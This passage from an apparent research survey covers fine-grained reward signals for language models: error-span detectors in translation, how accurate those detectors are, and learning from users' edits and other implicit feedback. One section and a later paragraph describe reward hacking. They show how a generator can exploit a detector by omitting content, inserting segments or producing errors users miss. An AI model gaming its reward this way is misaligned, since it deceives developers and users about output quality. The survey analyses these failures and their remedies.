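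Ramos and colleagues compared the metrics with the judgement of two professional translators on WMT18, an older set of English–German texts. The translators rated 200 randomly chosen segments from 0 to 100.

| Training | COMET-22 | xCOMET | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.18 | 94.97 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Then preference pairs | 87.02 | 95.31 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Then one reward per translation | 87.18 | 95.55 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
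| Then token rewards | 88.27 | 96.18 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

The model trained with token rewards scored more than a point higher on COMET-22 than the one trained with whole-translation rewards. The first translator saw practically no difference between the two models' translations, and the second slightly preferred those from the model with whole-translation rewards. Their average scores were 61.5 for token rewards and 62.2 for whole-translation rewards, effectively a tie.

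A second study used a stronger translation model, with 7 billion parameters, and longer, more recent texts from WMT24, sampled equally from four length ranges. Translations averaged a rating of 82.6 with token rewards, 2.3 points higher than with whole-translation rewards. The lead was clearer on longer texts, as would be expected if credit assignment gets harder with length.

The human ratings deserve more weight than the metric gains because xCOMET both trained the generator and scored it. A model that learns to avoid whatever xCOMET marks will get a better xCOMET score even if the marks are wrong. COMET-22 belongs to the same family of metrics, so it may share some of xCOMET's mistakes. On WMT18, token rewards also scored 0.9 points higher on BLEURT, a separate learned metric, but half a point lower on BLEU.

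Rewarding individual tokens did not help when the rewards came from a poor metric. Ramos and colleagues also rewarded tokens by their contribution to BLEU, and on WMT18 this did no better than one BLEU reward per translation. Better metrics are slower, and xCOMET takes about 400 times as long per token as BLEU.

### How accurate the detectors are

Detectors and human annotators still disagree about most of the text they mark. On translations into three language pairs, Guerreiro and colleagues measured F1 by character, which gives partial credit for partly correct spans. The larger xCOMET model averaged 0.280, and GPT-4, prompted with a few examples, averaged 0.262. Without a reference translation, xCOMET's average fell to 0.255.

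Zhang and colleagues, who developed the TWA method for training directly on marks, found even lower accuracy when they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark errors in their own translation model's output. Gemini's F1 was 0.19. Only 14% of the text it marked was in a human-marked error, and it found 29% of the text that people had marked. Marking every character gives an F1 of 0.20 if 11% of the text is wrong, as in their English–German training data, and might have scored higher on their model's translations, which were worse than that data. They see Gemini's inaccuracy as a reason to train on human marks directly.

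Human agreement is a fairer standard for xCOMET's 0.28 than a perfect score. In the study by Riley and colleagues, separate groups of raters reached agreement of only 0.31 to 0.32 before they revised their marks. The texts and scoring rules differ, but xCOMET's score looks much less poor by comparison.

Blatant errors are easier to detect. Guerreiro and colleagues took translations in which xCOMET had found nothing wrong and used software to insert a serious error in each. In Chinese–English, the smaller model, which Ramos and colleagues later used for rewards, missed 0.2% of the negation errors and 3.2% of the changed numbers. The larger model was worse at some kinds of error, missing 17% of those in which the software had replaced a phrase with plausible new words. The test counted a mark anywhere in the translation as success, so it did not measure whether xCOMET located the error correctly.

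### The choice of yardstick

Comparisons between detectors depend heavily on the scoring rule, as Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, demonstrated. Suppose a person marks "1899" and a detector marks "completed in 1899", which is 17 characters long. Three reasonable rules give very different results:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
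|---|---|---|---|
| Spans must match exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any shared character counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for the shared part | 0.24 | 1 | 0.38 |

When Perrella and colleagues artificially lengthened the spans marked by four detectors, the detectors' scores rose under the any-overlap rule. Requiring an exact match was too strict, since adding even a few characters reduced the scores almost to zero. The rule used in the 2025 competition for translation metrics gives long spans more weight than short ones, although annotators assign severity without regard to length.

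The averaging method also affects how detectors rank. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in the researchers' test sets had no marked errors. A detector that marks nothing gets a perfect score on each of these, so giving every translation equal weight favours detectors that mark very little. One competition entry came last of 13 when the researchers pooled all the spans, and first when they averaged over translations.

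They recommend pooling the spans and giving credit for the shared part. By that measure, the best detector on the 2025 data was Qwen3 235B, a general-purpose language model they only prompted for the task. A version of GemSpanEval came second, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes as a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on human marks. The larger xCOMET came fifth.

Petrushkov and colleagues found that approving wrong words did more harm than leaving out correct ones. This suggests that recall matters more than precision when predicted error spans are used as a reward, though their method ignored rejected words rather than penalising them.

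Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, found that a longer checklist of error types made a language model find more errors but also raise more false alarms. They trained small classifiers to choose a suitable checklist for each translation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this gave a word-level F1 of 0.34 on Chinese–English, with a recall of almost 70%. Those two figures imply a precision of about 22%, so annotators had accepted nearly four in five of the words it marked.

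*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) likewise describes accurate error detection and the balance between precision and recall as persistent challenges. WMT (2026), the latest edition of this annual translation conference, nonetheless made detecting error spans its first evaluation task, and the organisers automatically convert the entries into quality scores and checks for error-free segments for two further tasks.

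### Detectors trained without human marks

In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) trained an error detector without human marks, because these are expensive and inconsistent. They started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about 200,000 translations. The model produced 256 lists of possible errors for each translation. The researchers scored each list by its average agreement with the others, trained the model on the highest-scoring lists, and repeated the process with the improved model. Some versions also used the lowest-scoring lists as bad examples.

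The table compares one of their best versions, after two rounds, with the alternatives. The first results column shows agreement with human marks, and the second shows agreement with human rankings of translation systems.

| Detector | Span agreement | System agreement | Errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger xCOMET | 0.889 | 0.757 | – |
| Qwen3, prompted only | 0.874 | 0.851 | 32,500 |
| Qwen3, trained on human marks | 0.915 | 0.826 | 17,200 |
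| Qwen3, trained on its own marks | 0.933 | 0.864 | 35,600 |
| Human annotators | – | – | 24,500 |

The self-trained detector scored best on both measures. Lyu and colleagues warn that the span measure favours it, because they used the same measure to choose its training data. System agreement does not have this problem, but on that measure the detector beat the untrained model by only 0.013. All the Qwen3 models trained on human marks did worse than the untrained one on system agreement. For judging individual translations, the two trained detectors in the table were practically equal.

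The self-trained detector marked 45% more errors than the human annotators, and the one trained on human annotations marked 30% fewer. Some of the additional errors are probably real, since annotators who work quickly overlook many. Others may be false alarms that the model produces consistently. Choosing the list with the most agreement removes accidental mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the lists contain. A third round brought no consistent improvement, apparently because the lists had become too similar for their agreement to be informative.

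Reducing the need for annotators took a lot of computation. Training all the models occupied 48 high-end graphics processors almost continuously for ten weeks, mostly to generate the lists. The detector learned without human marks, but the researchers still needed them to test whether it worked. They did not use the detector as a reward for a translation model.

### How a generator can exploit a detector

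A detector that works well on ordinary text can fail as a reward. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, and an undetected error scores as well as correct text. Suppose a generator makes two kinds of error equally often, and the detector catches only one. Training will reduce that kind but won't penalize the other, which will become more common if it helps the generator avoid the detected kind. The detector's error count will fall even if this happens.

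The experiment by Wu and colleagues is an example. When nothing penalised irrelevance, the generator copied passages at length, and its completeness score reached 0.74, compared with 0.27 when all three detectors were in use. But the share of sentences judged true fell from 82.5% to 77.1%, and the overlap with human-written answers also fell.

The generator could also raise its reward by adding commas, because they divide a sentence into more segments and the relevance detector rewards each segment separately. "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" counts as one segment and can receive 0.3, while "The Eiffel Tower, in Paris, was completed in 1889" counts as three and can receive 0.9. Wu and colleagues do not report that their generator learned to do this, and the drift penalty discourages such habits.

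A translation model can avoid marked errors by leaving out content, because a detector that labels words in the output cannot label missing ones. GemSpanEval can report an omission by quoting the source text, but the competition's span task ignores such reports. A reward based only on spans in the translation would therefore let the model drop a difficult clause without penalty, unless the severity map assigns a positive reward to correct words or another reward checks completeness.

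Translation systems appear to have already adapted to the metrics that developers train them on. In the 2025 competition, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings averaged 0.71 over all translation systems. It rose to 0.77 when the organisers kept only systems whose developers were unlikely to have tuned them to automatic metrics. The agreement for BLEU, which few developers now use as a training target, was 0.77 in both cases.

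Developers can limit exploitation by strengthening the drift penalty, stopping training early or combining detectors with different weaknesses. They can also have people mark fresh outputs and retrain the detector on them. Wu and colleagues kept their detectors fixed during reinforcement learning, so as the generator changed, its outputs looked less and less like the detectors' training data. Marking fresh outputs would address this directly, but it requires some of the human annotation that the detector was meant to replace.

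### Reasoning steps, image regions and written critiques

In mathematical reasoning, the unit of feedback is a step of the solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* showed that a model trained on step labels can pick out good solutions from a large set, but using such a model as a reward has proved harder. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that step-level reward models were not worth the extra computation in training its reasoning model R1. Its researchers found it hard to define a step and to decide automatically whether one was correct, and they warned that generators exploit such reward models. They instead used rules that check the final answer. The 2026 methods that look only for the first wrong step avoid some of these problems.

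For generated images, annotators can mark regions instead of words. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Liang, He and colleagues had people annotate 18,000 images, marking regions that were implausible, such as a distorted hand, or that didn't match the prompt. The annotators also marked the words of the prompt that the image failed to depict. The researchers trained a model to predict these marks, then used it to help choose good images for fine-tuning a generator and to select regions for an editing model to redraw. Both uses are less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit the prediction model's mistakes, because they don't repeatedly optimize the generator against its predictions.

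Written criticism can also become token rewards. *Text2Grad* (2025) links each phrase of a critique to the words it concerns and converts these links into positive or negative rewards for spans. A reward model then learns to write critiques of new outputs and to assign the span rewards, which PPO uses to train the generator. Text2Grad did better than reinforcement learning with a single score on summarisation, programming and question answering. Unlike a marked span, a critique can explain why a passage is wrong, but most of that explanation is lost when the method converts it into numbers. The generator also learns from the wrong words if the reward model links a valid criticism to the wrong span.

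## Learning from the edits people make to an assistant's drafts

Keeping an error detector accurate takes a steady supply of newly marked text, which is expensive. People who use writing and coding assistants already correct the software's drafts every day because they need the finished text or code. For example, someone who fixes a sentence in a drafted email before sending it produces a correction without being asked or paid.

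Suppose an assistant drafts the Eiffel Tower sentence and the user changes "1899" to "1889". If the software logs the request, the draft and the edited version, a developer can use this edit in three ways.

| Signal | In the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Target text | The sentence with "1889" | Supervised fine-tuning on the edited version |
| Preference | The edited version over the draft | DPO or a similar method |
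| Cost | One edit in 12 tokens, or 0.083 | Reinforcement learning that favours drafts with a low predicted cost |

The three signals differ more when the user changes nothing. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the draft, and the edit distance is zero, the best possible value. DPO provides no training signal because the two texts are identical.

### Learning from partial improvements

A user may stop editing when a draft is good enough, so the edited text is often better than the draft but not ideal. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) develops a theory for this situation, in which a system presents an output in each round and the user returns a somewhat better one. Its examples include web searches and a user correcting a machine-translated wiki page.

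The theory measures how much an edit helps. Let U be the value of a text to the user, y the draft, y′ the edited version and y* the best possible text. An edit is α-informative if

U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α × [U(y*) − U(y)]

If the draft is worth 4, the edited version 7 and the best text 10, the edit closes half the gap, so α can be as high as 0.5. The system never receives these values and doesn't need α as an input.

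Shivaswamy and Joachims analysed a simple algorithm that scores each text by a weighted sum of its features. After every edit, it adds the features of the edited version to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. If the user's values also follow a weighted sum, the average shortfall from the best text over T rounds is at most

(ξ_1 + … + ξ_T) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

Here R limits the size of the features, ‖w*‖ is the size of the user's true weights, and ξ_t is how far edit t falls short of the assumed improvement. If every edit delivers that improvement, the first term is zero, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. Halving α doubles the bound, so small improvements slow learning but don't prevent it. If edits regularly make texts worse, more rounds cannot remove the resulting error.

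Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour reveals real improvements, using records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They reordered each list so that the results the student had clicked came first. The new order was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, judging by human assessors' ratings. The preferences inferred from clicks were also accurate when the researchers had shown students the results in reverse order.

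*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to neural networks and used DPO to learn from the edits. A language model already trained for each task simulated the user. In one version, it rewrote only the end of each draft, and rewriting just the last five tokens of a summary was enough to improve the model being trained. In another, the simulated user returned one of its own answers that was only slightly better than the draft.

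After a model was trained on these barely better answers, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's in 67% of comparisons. The figure was 56% when the training data instead compared two of the model's own outputs. The 67% figure held when the simulated user sometimes returned a worse answer, which happened in more than 35% of the feedback in some runs. However, the simulated user's answers came from a model already good at the task, so they contained knowledge that comparisons between the trained model's own outputs could not provide.

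### Which signal to use

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed all three signals together. They write that they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits, although coactive learning addresses much of the same problem. In their setting, a developer trains a model on a log of requests, drafts and edited versions. The model then serves users for a limited number of rounds, and the aim is to keep the total amount of editing low. The ideal model, p*, minimises the expected edit cost plus the usual penalty for differing from the model that wrote the drafts.

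The analysis of the first two signals assumes that users edit towards this ideal. If q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user changes draft y into y′, then

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = p*(y′ | x) / p*(y | x)

Under the equation, if the ideal model, p*, is 50 times as likely to write the sentence with "1889" as the one with "1899", users must be 50 times as likely to change 1899 to 1889 as the reverse. Taken literally, this rules out a careful user who makes the correction but never the reverse, because p* gives even the wrong date some probability. Misra and colleagues intend the equation as a smooth approximation, like the Bradley–Terry assumption about preferences.

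They also assume that users turn any draft into the best answer with probability at least γ. Together, the two assumptions imply that one round of editing shrinks the gap between the distribution of drafts and that of the ideal model's output to at most 1 − γ times its original size. The gap is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. If the gap is 0.8, edits with γ = 0.75 reduce it to 0.2 or less, but edits with γ = 0.1 might leave it at 0.72.

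Three theorems give the number of logged edits that is enough to bring a model within ε of the ideal.

**Fine-tuning on the edited text** needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², but an additional error remains that grows with the gap between the edited text and what the user wanted. More data cannot remove this error, because the model learns to write what users settled for. Fine-tuning therefore suits users whose edits bring the text close to what they want.

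**Preference learning** has no such remaining error, and γ does not appear in its bound. Partial edits are enough because the method needs only the direction of improvement. The number of edits is proportional to

C / (β² × σ′(V)² × ε²)

The coverage coefficient C is large if the logged pairs reveal little about ranking errors on texts that other candidate models would write. V limits how far apart training can push DPO's implied rewards, and σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid function. Raising V from 2 to 5 makes the bound about 250 times as large, so the guarantee weakens quickly if the model has to change a lot.

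**Learning the cost** means training a model to predict how much users will edit a draft and using those predictions in reinforcement learning. The bound depends on how complicated the cost function is and how often the original model already writes what the ideal model would. For example, if the ideal model gives a text a probability of 0.5 and the original model gives it 0.0001, that text alone adds 0.5²/0.0001, or 2,500, to one of the factors in the bound. The result therefore suits simple cost functions and models that are already close to the ideal, and it does not rely on the assumptions about how users edit. But the algorithm has to find, for each text, the highest cost consistent with the log, which Misra and colleagues call computationally impractical in general.

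Fine-tuning leaves this error after a single round of training. In an appendix, Misra and colleagues analyse a system that repeatedly collects edits of its latest drafts and retrains on them. Each round removes part of the remaining error, so the average error tends towards zero even if each edit only partly corrects the draft.

### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested fine-tuning and preference learning on summary and email writing. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote the drafts, and Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters simulated the user. The user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of source document, such as bullet points for one type and a question-and-answer format for another. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every relevant preference, while a "weak" user applied only a random selection of them.

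The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. They tested all the trained models with the strong user, over 200 rounds. The table shows the average number of edits per word of the draft, where lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
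| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results partly fit the theory. For summaries, partial edits removed almost all the benefit of fine-tuning, while for emails, DPO did equally well with either user's edits. But the theory does not explain why DPO trained on the strong user's summaries did worse than no training, or why it did better with the weak user's edits.

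Combining the two losses worked far better for summaries than using either alone. The fine-tuning loss may have kept the edited text probable while DPO pushed the draft down, much as fine-tuning before DPO helped with image descriptions. For emails with a weak user's edits, however, the combined loss barely improved on the untrained model. Misra and colleagues suspect that they weighted the two losses wrongly, because they chose the relative weight by how well the model predicted edited text rather than by how much editing its drafts needed.

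The last row of the table uses a bandit algorithm, which learns while the assistant is in use which of several options works best. It tries each trained model once, then repeatedly picks the one with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − a × √(log t / N)

where t is the round, N is the number of times it has used that model, and a is a constant. The deduction is larger for models it has seldom tried, so one unlucky draft doesn't rule a model out. The algorithm needs no retraining, but it spends some rounds on worse models. Its largest gap to the best method in any column was 0.159, practically the same as 0.161 for the combined loss. The main patterns held when a different language model played the user in the test.

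No people took part in these experiments, and the researchers did not test learning from cost because it was too hard to implement. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off every output once it began repeating 200 characters, and a real product would also have to cut off such outputs or prevent the repetition. Some errors came from applying the wrong preference. For example, one model summarised a research paper as questions and answers, although the user wanted emojis and foreshadowing.

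### Writing preferences down instead of retraining

A company with millions of users cannot easily fine-tune a separate large model for each of them. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) add that fine-tuning can undo the safety behaviour a developer has already tested. Their framework, PRELUDE, leaves the model unchanged and uses past edits to infer a written description of what the user wants, which the user can read and correct.

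Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It compares the new request with earlier ones and retrieves the preferences it inferred for the most similar, usually one or five.
2. If there are several, a language model combines them into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. If the user edits the draft substantially, a language model infers a preference that would explain the changes. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used.
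5. It stores the result with a numerical representation of the request.

If someone turns summaries of encyclopedia articles into short lists, CIPHER might store "bullet points, brief" and use it for the next such article.

Gao and colleagues devised the summary and email tasks, using GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. Misra and colleagues later adapted these tasks. The table shows the total number of token edits over 200 rounds. The CIPHER result for each task is from the best of four versions.

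| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all requests, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single preference for all requests made summaries worse than no learning, because a style that suited one type of document was wrong for another. Describing past edits worked better than showing them to the model, and used less than half as much text. But CIPHER's summaries needed five times as much editing as those written with the true preferences. Its inferred preference was closer to the correct preference than to the other four in only about half of the rounds.

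Edits made by GPT-4 may be easier for GPT-4 to explain than edits made by people. In a small check, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the method that showed past edits. Three other people were given 20 outputs to edit from CIPHER and from the assistant that knew the true preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged and 77% of the other assistant's. These editors followed preferences the researchers had given them, so the study does not test whether CIPHER can infer people's own preferences.

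### How professional writers edit

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, studied human edits of fiction, essays and other creative writing. Eighteen professional writers and writing students made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs by three language models. They labelled each edit with a reason, such as cliché, awkward wording or unnecessary explanation. A batch of 25 paragraphs typically took three hours and paid $100. CH-Wang and colleagues object that expert editing is mentally demanding and hard to scale, which is one reason they asked people only to mark spans.

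Other writers ranked the original text, a writer's edit and a language model's edit, and put the writer's edit first in 65% of comparisons. In half of the comparisons the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked, and in the other half it found the passages itself. Its edits had the same average rank, 1.99 out of 3, in both halves, so the human marks brought no visible benefit. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting is a greater obstacle than finding the faults.

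In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) then used the edits to train reward models. They treated each edited paragraph as preferred to its original and used the writers' quality scores as ratings. Trained on about 1,000 edited paragraphs, their best model matched 74% of 4,729 human judgements of writing quality, while prompted general-purpose models did little better than chance. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising human writing, since many test pairs compared human text with machine text. In a separate test, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's choice between revisions in 66% of cases, and in 72% when its scores differed by more than one point.

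### Feedback from products in use

The patent-translation study is still a useful test of learning from real people's edits. Several newer experiments use other data from people's interactions with chatbots.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system at Meta that learns from "Love" reactions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive one, then combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 28%. This shows that a company can train a chatbot on its users' behaviour and measure the effect in the product. But the tests counted the same reactions that training rewarded, so the rise doesn't show that the answers improved in other ways.

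Follow-up messages can be more specific than reactions, for example when a user asks for clarification. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) collected such messages from two large sets of chatbot conversations. Training on what users said, and not only on whether they were satisfied, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones, so more detailed feedback is not always more useful for training.

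### What an edit log leaves out

People may leave text unchanged because they approve of it, overlook a mistake, decide that a small fault isn't worth fixing, or abandon the draft. Misra and colleagues assign zero cost to every unedited draft, so an ignored draft would count as perfect unless the software also records whether the person used it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty with users' behaviour in general. The data contain no definite negative examples, and the people and outputs that generate feedback are not a representative sample.

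Even a careful log of edits will leave out errors that users miss. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain a wrong date and users correct half of them. Ten of the 90 unedited drafts, or 11%, are then wrong but count as perfect. A system trained to minimise editing could learn to write errors that are hard to notice, because users wouldn't correct them.

Edit distance also measures how much text changed rather than how much the change mattered. Changing "1899" to "1889" counts as one token edit, while replacing "was completed in" with "dates from" counts as three. In the study of creative writing, the correlation between a paragraph's initial quality score and the amount of editing was −0.31, so quality scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in editing.

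Users also disagree about what to change. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they averaged 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. On average, 57% of the text one writer selected was also selected by another, but only 23% was selected for the same reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider this variety healthy because it keeps everyone's text from sounding the same. A single model trained on everyone's edits would tend to lose that variety. Training on one person's edits avoids this problem but leaves far less data and reinforces that person's mistakes.

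Some edits reflect information that the model lacked. For example, a user may change the day in a drafted invitation from Tuesday to Thursday because a colleague has replied that Tuesday is impossible. The draft was reasonable when the assistant wrote it, but all three signals mark it as faulty. People can also change their minds about what they want to say. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may shift over time or depend on facts outside the request.

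Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the writers' edits, not counting deletions, changed the meaning, though they warn that the line between edits that change meaning and edits that don't is fuzzy. In one case, a writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with the detail that a character had not told the others her boyfriend was black. The new detail makes the story more specific, but nothing in the draft suggested it. Training on such additions to factual texts could teach a model to invent details, just as training on a stronger model's descriptions made an image-description system hallucinate more.

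### Privacy

An edit log can reveal more than the finished text does. The logged request may include the contents of a document or the user's calendar, both of which Misra and colleagues list as possible inputs. The log also keeps what the user deleted. If someone removes a medical detail from a draft email to keep it private, a preference pair would still preserve that detail in the rejected text.

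Tucker and colleagues warn that language models trained in the ordinary way can memorise and leak their training data, and they leave open whether DPO has the same problem. They want companies to make sure users understand that their edits may be used for personalisation. They also expect learning from edits to favour large companies, which have more users and therefore more data.

CIPHER needs to store only a numerical representation of each request and a short written preference, not the original text. This reduces the amount of private text in storage, and users can inspect the preferences. But a description of how someone writes to their family or their manager can be sensitive.

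Recording other kinds of behaviour raises similar concerns. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid participants as they read chatbot answers, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. An assistant could collect such data even from people who never edit a draft, and they might not realise they were giving feedback.
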